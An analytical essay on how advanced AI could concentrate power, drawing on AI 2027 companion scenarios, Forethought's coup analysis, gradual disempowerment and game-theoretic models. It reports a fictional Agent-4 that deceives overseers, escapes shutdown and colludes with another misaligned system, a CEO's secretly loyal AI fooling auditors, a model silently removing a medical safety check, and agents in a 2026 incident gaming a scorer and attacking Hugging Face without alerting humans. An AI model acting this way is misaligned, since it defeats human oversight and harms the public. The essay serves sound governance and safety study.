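The scenario *AI 2027* has an ending in which people slow AI development and keep control of the AI systems. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 companion story by Alex Kastner for the AI Futures Project, recounts how power is consolidated in that ending. The government partly nationalises AI, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down rival projects and give their computing power to the leading company, OpenBrain. An Oversight Committee takes charge, and the company's chief executive is only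 one of several members. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls this extreme consolidation of power a less-than-desirable part of the ending.

Once one committee controls one system, the factions' main dispute is over whose interests the specification should serve. An instruction to obey the committee doesn't settle what the system should do if the members split evenly or a majority orders something illegal. The president's appointees have reason to want the president to have the final say, while the company's representatives would prefer a rule that protects the company. People outside the committee would want the system to serve the public even if the committee unanimously ordered otherwise, but they have no representative on the committee to argue for this.

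Forethought considers three ways of settling cases where an AI system's specification is unclear, and finds a risk of misuse in each. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote the specification, the writers may have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Courts can't do this today, because an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the government. If the system interprets the text by itself, it may act on a loophole that no one foresaw. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the specification on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before relying on it.

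One reader of the companion story asked for a version with a power struggle inside the committee, which the slowdown ending doesn't have. 80,000 Hours tells a similar story. An invented company called Apex AI gets only three of nine seats on a government council, but it also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and defeat by China, and the proposal fails. The other six members still have their votes, but they have lost any independent way to judge what they are voting on.

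### The chief executive who takes over quietly

In the companion story, OpenBrain's chief executive acts before the government does. By July 2027, AI systems do most of the company's research. He expects officials to panic soon and either nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control. He would not dare ask his engineers to make the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him, but he has private use of a model that never refuses requests or records conversations.

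He still needs a few people to give him access he lacks, though his AI assistants do the rest of the work. He uses a recent spy scandal as an excuse for a confidential investigation, and under that cover he gets compliant employees in the security and safety teams to grant the access without knowing its purpose.

The president then creates an Oversight Committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but the next generation of systems is already loyal to the chief executive. Some committee members think about seizing more power. The AI system talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks, and they settle for their shares. The committee now looks like a balance of power, although the chief executive is the only member with any real control over the system.

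In early 2028, the committee lobbies for a merger of all American projects, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies distrust their old competitor and demand that their own AI systems examine his. The government agrees, but his system is so much stronger than theirs that it can deceive them. The examination finds nothing wrong, but the rivals don't believe the result. They are very envious of him, and officials attribute their doubts to that.

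Later that year, the system spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It writes the chief executive's speeches and gently promotes favourable stories about him on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. Without needing to stage a coup, the chief executive replaces the other advisers one at a time, until Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first and meet the president only for the ceremony.

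Each faction in the story still has some power when it loses. Employees could deny him access, but each sees only one small request. The committee could vote against him, but it takes advice from his system. The rivals are suspicious but have no proof, and voters choose a president after months of news that his system helped select.

According to the AI Futures Project, this kind of takeover rests on four assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, outsiders cannot check what those goals are, one company is well ahead of the rest, and its chief executive wants power enough to take it. The project concedes that the first two are in tension, because a developer who cannot inspect a system's goals will have trouble knowing whether they are the right ones. It also thinks such a takeover is less likely if making AI systems safe requires a government-run slowdown, since officials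 would then be watching the company closely.

Members of the team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, if the AI systems themselves don't take over. The story draws heavily on the Forethought paper, so it illustrates the paper's argument more than it provides separate evidence for it.

### From concentrated wealth to political power

Power could also concentrate without anyone planning it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how economic steps that each look sensible at the time could lead to the end of democracy. He presents this as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

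He begins with governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind China. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help pay for their research, and protect them from spies and competitors. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and the firms that sell AI applications. Their customers become dependent on them, because a firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around an AI model can't easily go back. The AI company can then raise the price and take most of what the customer gains from using the model.

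The companies then acquire political power, partly through the tax system. As AI replaces workers, income tax revenue falls while more people need welfare payments. The government has to get the money from the AI companies, which negotiate a say in how it is spent. The companies could also punish a critic by cutting off access to their models or by quietly providing a worse service, which would be hard to prove.

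Carvalho thinks democratic institutions could break down even if the AI industry stays competitive. European elites accepted welfare states and wider voting rights in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared revolts and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. If machines do the work and AI surveillance makes protest difficult, both reasons disappear, and so does any selfish reason to pay the public a basic income. He cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and that these purchases reduced it.

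He gives an example of how the rich might then withdraw from everyone else. A family that owns a car factory now sells the cars, pays taxes and spends the profit on food, clothing and servants. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to supply its own household labour and grow its own food. It would then have few employees and make few purchases for a government to tax.

Cheap AI is the main thing that could interrupt this concentration of economic power. Carvalho, writing days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, accepts that leading companies would lose much of their power if anyone could run a model of similar quality. Profits might still go to a few firms that sell applications. Control through the loss of mutual dependence doesn't require a monopoly, but it does require elections to stop working as a check, because a voting majority that could still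 enforce its decisions could tax the factory itself. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might continue but happen too slowly to matter, with misinformation and lobbying distorting the votes.

Carvalho's preferred remedy for concentrated power is competition policy that considers how much of the economy one person controls, as well as market shares. His example is an investor with 51% of a $100 billion company, which owns 51% of ten smaller companies, each of which owns 51% of ten more. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho expects the AI industry to resist such a policy and says citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions to get it.

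### Would rivals notice in time?

The argument that one faction will take control is weakest where it depends on powerful people overlooking or ignoring a threat to themselves. Heads of rival companies, generals and party leaders all have a lot to lose, and some people in the industry saw the danger early. The AI Futures Project recounts an email from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. In it, Sutskever warned against a company structure in which a fellow founder could become a dictator if he chose to.

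A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation of the public could multiply the chief executive's odds by more than ten. If his odds were otherwise 1 to 1,000, that would raise them only to 1 to 100. The commenter had little confidence in this estimate and admitted not knowing how hard it is to shift political power by adjusting social media. Kastner argued in further comments that a very capable system could tailor its nudges to each person's emotional triggers across the internet, but neither of them had measurements of such effects.

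The story also contains a long series of checks, most of which fail for the same reason, that the leading system is much better than any system or person examining it. Multiplying their chances of failure together, as if they were independent, would wrongly suggest that the takeover is nearly impossible. The rival companies, the committee and the military testers will probably all miss the secret loyalty if the lead is large enough, but any one of them might find it if the lead is small. The chance of a secret takeover therefore depends mainly on the size of the lead.

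In the story, OpenBrain has a lead of three to six months, which would matter little in most industries but could matter a lot once AI systems speed up their own development. 80,000 Hours lists reasons such a gap might not appear. Self-improvement could stall and let competitors catch up, or cheaper methods could let many more companies reach the front. The AI Futures Project agrees that close competitors would make it harder for one group to act alone.

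Competition gives much less protection against a leader who demands loyalty openly. In another of Forethought's examples, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the government will put his directives first. Newspapers protest and officials resign. He replaces the officials with AI systems, and the judges allow it. His opponents notice what he is doing in time, but their resignations give him more posts to automate.

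### Countermeasures

Forethought's countermeasures aim to ensure that several groups can detect and stop a takeover. An army should buy its AI systems from several suppliers, so that one supplier's secret loyalty would not be enough for a coup. The suppliers must also use different companies' AI to design those systems, or a single compromised model could end up in all of them. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to seize the state. Large operations might need approval from several officials, with courts able to veto unlawful orders. Human operators should also have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI system's judgement.

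How widely to share a capability depends on how dangerous it is. The paper recommends opening strategic advice to the public where possible, or at least to every political party and to the company's staff and auditors. Hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Weapons research should stay closely held, but more than one branch of government should supervise it. Sharing always carries some risk, because each new user might misuse the capability or let it be stolen, but the paper strongly recommends against leaving any of these capabilities with a single actor.

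Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties in the model, and would have access to its internal workings, its training data and the records of how the company built it. Inside the company, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review changes. These rules would have to bind the chief executive as well as junior staff. The AI Futures Project believes that a government that took the problem seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing their own goals.

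Forethought accepts that a leader who wants power could remove some of the safeguards in his way, but expects others to survive. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and cancelling shared access or joint decisions would hurt other powerful people, who could fight back. Safeguards that impose little burden are harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency. Many leaders might also take power if the chance arose but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it.

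The argument from opportunism is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't require the safeguards to withstand a determined attack. Terms of service give weaker protection. A president who can use emergency powers to take a company's computing power, as in both of the OpenBrain stories, can probably make the company rewrite a contract too. Forethought's remaining hope is that leaders will agree on strong protections now, before any of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That gives the leaders of the second- and third-placed companies a good reason to sign, but anyone who already expects to win has much less reason to.

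Factions can also use safeguards against each other. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter tentatively suggested that cynical leaders might respond to the risk of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. A president could announce an audit office, fill it with loyalists and give it access to every leading model. This would nominally satisfy much of Forethought's list, but it would also give the president's faction the kind of access that the list is meant to prevent any one group from having.

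## The view that AI systems will gain from human rivalry

The chief executive in Kastner's story wins because his AI system reliably does what he wants. Other writers doubt that any faction will have a system this reliable. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended, and think human rivalry would help such systems. A faction that distrusts its own AI system may keep using it, because giving it up would leave the faction weaker than its opponents.

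The main story of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which starts from *AI 2027* and changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, resists when people decide to shut it down. Kokotajlo, commenting on the new story, admits that Agent-4 gave up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

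### Two companies merge and two AI systems judge each other

The three companies are nearly level, so they hurry their models to market to raise money. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication software, and the model removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive-care patients die. The model had recognised the danger but did not report it. After protests in several states, Congress makes the companies give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain, which is in the lead, devotes 3%.

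Competition makes these companies less careful, but it also puts their models into public use early enough for people to see what can go wrong. The story relies heavily on this early warning. One reader commented that the public would soon forget four deaths, and guessed that changing policy would take about 10,000.

In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers explain why they distrust Agent-4. NeuroMorph and Elaris had already discussed merging to beat OpenBrain, and the scandal leads them to go ahead. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company, NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes its president, and the two sides agree to make Elaris's Elara-3 their only leading model.

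The US president then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. People who believe in a balance of power recommend much the same thing. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 is more capable and casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous.

If officials shut down their best system, China may win the race, and if they keep a misaligned one running, the AI will win it. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to turn it off. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

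### Why a government would take in an AI system it distrusts

Agent-4 deceives its overseers and gets copies of itself out of their reach before they can shut it down. It allies with the leading Chinese system, which is also misaligned. Chinese leaders already think the United States wants to dominate the world, so they readily believe that Washington turned Agent-4 off for refusing to help. They still freeze their own copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, and they lose little by doing so because the Chinese system is now nearly as capable.

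Agent-4 contacts the leaders of several dozen smaller countries and concedes that they have good reason not to trust it completely. It argues that they should trust the United States even less, because American companies have most of the world's computing power for training AI and could build a superintelligence within a year. It adds that any country that runs Agent-4 can watch what it does and switch it off. It also tells leaders who might be tempted what it could do for them personally.

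Washington threatens to restrict trade with any country that hosts Agent-4 and to expel that country's diplomats. It offers 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that accept inspections of their data centres, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, because they would rather have their own copies of Agent-4 than depend on the United States. At first they use it only for low-stakes tasks. As war looks more likely, many let it choose targets for drones and missiles.

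A rough calculation shows why a government might agree to host Agent-4. Suppose it considers losing its independence to the United States as bad as losing it to an AI system. It puts the chance of American domination at 60% without Agent-4 and 30% with it. Each country that hosts the system adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a worldwide AI takeover. Hosting lowers the government's risk of American domination by 30 points and adds only 3 points to its risk of AI takeover, so it accepts. But if twelve governments do the same, the chance of a takeover rises by 36 points, and all twelve are worse off than if none had accepted. Countries that refused face the same added risk without any added protection from American domination.

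In *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the way AI systems could gain from human rivalry to the European conquest of North America. Native peoples knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but still invited them into their own disputes. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in exchange for military help, and his opponents would then need help from the French. After enough of these bargains, Europeans owned the whole country. Alexander expects the United States and China to bring AI systems into key positions in much the same way, and to put off asking whose side the systems are on.

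The comparison is weaker for the early stages. European powers had their own armies and home countries, while Agent-4 at first has little beyond the computers that people let it use. During the first few weeks, a host government could still remove it with little loss. Once the system runs the country's air defences, removing it would leave the country without them while facing a hostile neighbour.

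The American president makes a similar bet. When he learns that China has moved ahead, he uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris before testers have finished examining Elara-3. This turns out well because the story assumes that Elara-3 is trustworthy. The writer says he is more optimistic than the rest of the AI Futures Project about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the transfer would have given it most of the country's AI computing power.

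### The settlement

In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to. It thinks Agent-4 and the Chinese system are behind much of the hostility, and that these systems don't fear retaliation the way people do. The United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone force.

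The two misaligned systems had hoped for a wider war. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on people fighting each other. They also expect that American computing power will soon take Elara-3 far beyond them. So they approach Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The Chinese system gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

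These terms are very generous to the weaker side. If both sides believed the 10% estimate and cared only about their share of space, the humans could expect 90% on average from fighting. By accepting 25%, they give up 65 percentage points to avoid a war. In the story, this is because Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and its ally are much more willing to gamble, which helps them in the bargaining.

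The three systems then design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty on AI development. Only the highest levels of the American government know that it will also enforce the division of space. Consensus-1 needs special chips that take most of a year to make, and in the meantime governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. In later decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, which find out too late that their AI allies have betrayed them. Countries join a world government led by the United States, including the states that took in Agent-4 to escape American dominance.

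Kokotajlo finds the sequence of crisis and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The writer also considers war plausible, but chose the ending in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another where it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. The settlement is therefore much more speculative than the earlier steps, where governments act on fears they already have.

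### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that doesn't require any AI system to escape, deceive anyone or want power. Like Ball and Forethought, they start from the fact that rulers and owners have always needed other people, but they go further and suggest that the rulers and owners may lose control too.

People influence society deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence it because it can't run without them. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's output and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

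Competition gives every faction a reason to hand over work to AI systems. A company whose managers check each of its AI system's decisions about suppliers and investments will be slower than a rival that lets the system decide. Employing people also involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, and AI systems have few equivalent costs. Armies and tax offices face similar pressure from foreign competitors, and political leaders may like that AI systems don't take bribes or build up a following of their own.

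Any one of these organisations could in principle take the work back, but it would lose ground to competitors if it did so alone. Taking the work back also gets harder with time, because companies and students stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. After some years, few people may be left who could do the job. Countries face the same problem with laws that require human oversight. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least power.

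Madison's checks worked because each branch of government had its own reasons to resist the others. In this account, companies, governments and the public all have reasons to use more AI, so the state is less likely to restrain the economy, and public opinion is less likely to restrain the state. Power gained in one area tends to speed up the shift to AI in the others. A company that has replaced workers with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Friendlier laws and public attitudes then let it replace more workers. As governments come to rely on taxes from AI and need their citizens less, those citizens may be getting their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, which could make it harder for them to organise against these changes.

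Using one part of society to correct another can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would also increase the influence of any beliefs they got from AI-driven culture.

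Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with historical examples and reasoning about incentives, and have not measured how far the process has gone. They propose measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but acknowledge that there is no outside standard for judging how well a whole society serves human interests.

The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary people losing influence to everyone losing it. If AI systems do as they are told, their owners still have power, and the result is rule by a few people. The reply is that the owners would be supervising work too fast and complicated for them to follow, so their orders would have less and less effect. The paper also cites an argument by Millidge that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting out rich. This is good evidence that wealth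 doesn't protect its holders during rapid growth. But the landowners lost to other people, so the example is weak evidence that power can pass to machines.

### The agents in the July 2026 test

OpenAI's agents had a chance to act as a group during the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail how the agents organised themselves and why.

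Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and they tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

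Within days, the agents built something like an organisation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had done work that traced back to that agent. The agents made rules about who owned a piece of work and who could put it on hold or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Several agents ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the rest, sometimes under pressure from others.

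The incident shows that separation can fail, and it also weakens the hope that agents will report one another. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Nobody had asked the agents to watch for misconduct, though, so a system assigned to inspect a rival might behave differently.

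But the incident is only weak evidence that AI systems would act as a party with aims of their own. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set them. The investigators classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. They found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group. Agents showed little interest in hiding from humans. About 95% of those involved were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of what happened.

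Some of these findings are uncertain because the investigators had only six days on site and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about the behaviour of its own copies. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Collusion and exposure

AI systems from different developers may want different things, which should make it harder for them to combine against people. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander reports Kokotajlo's view that a system's deepest values may come from its original training, so all copies of one company's model would be on the same side. With three to ten companies able to train the largest models, there would be a handful of AI factions. They might make deals with one another, as countries do.

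AI systems can make a deal without sharing values. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese system have different goals, but each expects to end up powerless against the United States if it acts alone. Either would betray the other if it could seize power by itself, but neither ever can, so the alliance lasts.

This is less convincing as a reply because the two allied systems share an origin. The Chinese system began as a copy of an earlier OpenBrain model that Chinese spies had stolen. Elara-3, which a different company trained, opposes them until the final bargain. The story therefore leaves open whether misaligned systems with separate origins would trust each other enough to cooperate.

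Rival AI systems might also expose one another, and the honest ones would have some advantages. The AI Futures Project points out that a false story has inconsistencies that a true one lacks, and that people will support the systems they correctly recognise as trustworthy. A misaligned system has other advantages, because it can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence and doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law.

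In the scenario, Elara-3's accusation gets Agent-4 shut down in the United States, but many other governments don't believe it. The American government ran the test, and an American system made the accusation against a system that claimed to oppose American power. A government that already feared Washington would expect that accusation whether or not it was true. Rival factions would need to trust the examiner for exposure to work, and in most cases they would have to arrange this before the crisis began.

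If neither differences nor exposure stopped AI systems from gaining power, people might still survive as one faction among many. Alexander notes that Native Americans today keep their rights partly because other groups would fear losing their own if the government took those rights away. AI systems with many different values might similarly find it useful to keep a common system of law, and humans could live under its protection, though poor and with little influence. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance. This outcome would be less likely if there were only a few AI factions, each made up of identical copies, because such factions would have no minorities to protect.

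Another idea in the Astral Codex Ten post is to offer an amnesty. A government or company would promise any misaligned system that confessed some of what it wanted, perhaps a data centre of its own with free electricity. This wouldn't tempt a system that expected to take over the world, but one with a poor chance of doing so might prefer the guaranteed reward. Researchers could then learn what had gone wrong in its training and recall the other copies. Kokotajlo's main doubt was whether humans would keep the promise, since AI systems have no legal rights and a frightened public might demand that the government break it. Rival factions make the promise even less credible, because the next government may not feel bound by it. A system that doesn't believe the offer can look for a better one abroad, as Agent-4 did.

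## Whether a division of control can hold: the formal models

Human factions that agree to share an AI system have reason to doubt one another, because any of them may be able to break its word later. A misaligned system has the same reason to doubt an offer of amnesty. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of agreements like these. The models describe each faction with a few numbers, such as its strength or the value it puts on winning, and assume that it reasons correctly about what the others will do. The numbers in the examples are mostly illustrative, so they matter less than which changes make an agreement fail.

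### Factions that can expel one another

Suppose an AI project has three factions. The staff have a strength of 3, the government 4 and the company's leaders 5. Any group with more than half the total strength can expel everyone else for good. Those who remain divide the benefits in proportion to their strength, so each faction wants fewer partners. No faction can make a binding promise to spare an ally in the next round.

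Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) analyse games of this kind in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*. They call a coalition self-enforcing if no group inside it is both strong enough to expel the rest and safe from a further purge within itself. A single ruler is safe by definition. A pair is almost never safe, because the stronger partner has more than half of the pair's strength and can expel the weaker one.

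The three factions have a total strength of 12, and a group needs more than 6 to expel the rest, so any two can expel the third. But if the staff helped the government expel the leaders, the government would hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could expel the staff next. Likewise, the leaders could expel either the staff or the government if left alone with it. The weaker member of any pair therefore has reason to refuse to expel the third faction, so all three stay. By this reasoning, Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

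Now suppose the leaders' strength grows to 8 while the others' stays the same. The leaders outweigh the other two combined, 8 to 7, and can rule alone. This change comes without warning, because the leaders can't expel anyone at a strength of 6.9 but can expel everyone just above 7. If their AI systems increase their strength by 5% a month, they pass that point after seven months.

The strongest faction does not always win. Suppose an intelligence agency with a strength of 10 joins the original three factions. It has less than half of the new total of 22, so it can't rule alone, and none of the others would be safe in a coalition with it, either singly or in pairs. The original three have a combined strength of 12 and are safe together, so they expel it. The agency would do better if it could cut its strength to 4.5, because the staff and the government would then prefer it to the company's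 leaders as a partner. A very strong AI company might similarly gain from giving some of its computing power to others, provided it could not take that power back.

A rule meant to protect the factions can make the weakest one less safe. Suppose expulsion requires more than two thirds of the total strength. The government and the leaders together hold 9 of 12, which is enough to expel the staff. The leaders would then hold 5 of the remaining 9, or 56%, too little to expel the government. The government no longer has to fear the leaders, so it has no reason to protect the staff. Giving each faction a veto would avoid this flaw, but any one faction could then block every decision.

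Adding seats doesn't reliably make a council more stable either. Under majority rule, if members are nearly equal in strength, a council of three is stable, but a council of four, five or six will purge itself down to three. A council of seven is stable again, because three members are too few to expel the other four, and any larger group that expelled the rest would then break up itself.

Stability in this model depends entirely on fear of the next purge. Staff who care only about the coming year, or who believe the government's assurances, might help it expel the leaders. The model also represents strength as a single number, which suits drones or chips better than skills and legal powers, and it leaves out the strength a faction loses when it expels people whose skills it still needs.

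### The cost of competing for control

Expelling a faction takes no resources in the coalition model, but real struggles use up money, time and talent. The standard way to account for this is a contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each faction decides how much to spend, its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no faction gets back what it spent. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that economists use a family of such rules to convert each side's resources into its chance of success. Some rules, including Tullock's, use the ratio of the two sides' resources, and others use the difference.

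Take three equal factions that each value control of an AI system at 90. If two of them spend 20 each, the third can compare its options:

- If it spends 10, it has one chance in five of winning, for an expected gain of 18 − 10 = 8.
- If it spends 20, it has one chance in three, for a gain of 30 − 20 = 10.
- If it spends 30, it has three chances in seven, for a gain of about 38.6 − 30 = 8.6.

Each of the three factions does best by spending 20 when the other two do the same. Together they spend 60 on a prize worth 90, so the fight uses up two thirds of its value. In general, *n* equal factions each spend the value of the prize multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*².

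| Equal factions | Spending by each | Total spending | Share of the prize used up | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 67% | 10 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 72 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 81 | 90% | 0.9 |

All three factions would be better off sharing control equally and spending nothing, which would give each of them 30. But if two of them spent nothing, the third could spend 1 and win everything, for a gain of 89. They can share control this way only if something stops them from cheating.

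Factions use up more of the prize in fighting over it when they are equally matched. Suppose two factions compete for a prize worth 90, and one gets nine times as much out of each unit it spends. Each then spends 8.1, and the fight uses up 18% of the prize, compared with 50% if they were equal. The stronger side wins nine times out of ten, so neither has much reason to spend more. Rivals of similar strength are therefore good at preventing rule by one of them, but they are also likely to waste the most in the attempt. This is an argument for letting one faction lead, but it won't persuade the weaker side, whose expected gain in this example is 0.9.

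The cost also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If a faction's chances in the three-way contest depend on the square root of its spending, so that extra money makes less difference, each faction spends 10. If they depend on spending raised to the power of 1.5, each spends 30, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. People who expect the first superintelligence to settle everything will spend as if they were in the second kind of contest, even if they are wrong.

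Some of this spending is useful to society, because buying chips produces hardware, while lobbying and lawsuits produce little. The competition can also harm outsiders, as in a well-known model of AI races where teams neglect safety to get ahead.

### Shifting power and the commitment problem

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides prefer to a costly and risky fight. Each faction could take the share it would expect to win by fighting, and they could divide what they saved by staying at peace. He found essentially two reasons why rational sides might still fight. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

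The second of these is the commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may fight now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise. The declining side foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

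Suppose a government and an AI company are dividing the benefits of a system over ten equal periods, each worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the benefits of all the remaining periods and each side loses 0.5. The government has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight today, perhaps by seizing the data centres. After the first period the company will have a new model, and the government's chance will fall to 0.2.

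If the government fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. The company expects the same, so both would prefer to split the ten periods equally and get 5 each. But once the new model is ready, with nine periods left, the company could fight and expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.7. It will not accept less than that, which leaves at most 2.3 for the government. Even if the company gives up the whole first period, the government gets at most 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 by waiting, so it fights now for an expected 4.5.

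The company would like to prevent this by promising more. To match the 4.5, it would have to give the government 3.5 out of the last nine periods and keep 5.5. But by then the company could get 6.7 by fighting, and the government knows that. Even a sincere promise from the chief executive doesn't help much if the board could replace him or he could change his mind.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the government's chance of winning falls to the same 0.2, but in three equal steps from 0.5. The company can compensate the government along the way, because the government keeps some bargaining power for longer. By waiting, the government can get up to 4.9, more than the 4.5 it expects from fighting. So releasing new models more slowly could keep the peace even if it didn't change who was strongest in the end.

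A transfer of power that nobody can reverse would also work. In the original example, a peaceful bargain is possible if the government's later chance of winning is at least one third. The company might make such a transfer by giving the government its own copy of the model weights and the chips to run them, or by building data centres that need both parties' keys. Or both could rely on an outsider with enough force to punish whichever cheats, as medieval Genoa's clans did when they brought in a magistrate called a podestà.

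*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to countries that are racing to build superintelligence. It attributes a significant risk of pre-emptive war mostly to the commitment problem. Deterrence by sabotage involves the same problem, because the leading country can't credibly promise the one behind that it will be generous once it has superintelligence.

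There is also evidence that these models miss a reason for war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state wants peace because it will be stronger later. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A rising faction may attack if it thinks others will stop it from rising further. The chief executive in Kastner's story, who fears nationalisation, is in this position. Anyone who watches only the declining side for signs of a coup could therefore miss one by the rising side.

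### How long a lead has to be

A faction with the leading AI system has to decide whether its lead is long enough to use. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft paper *The Polarity Problem* offers a simple condition. They consider AI systems that seek power for themselves, and they assume that the leader can permanently disable any rival that has not yet prepared a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

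Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack. Lag time is how far the rival is behind the leader, and defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself once it has caught up. Suppose the rival is three months behind and needs one month to build its defences. The leader then wins with any attack that takes less than four months. If the rival is one month behind, as NeuroMorph is in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the attack must take less than two months.

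If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins with any lead, even a day. Each system's development time does not affect the result, because it is the same for both in the model.

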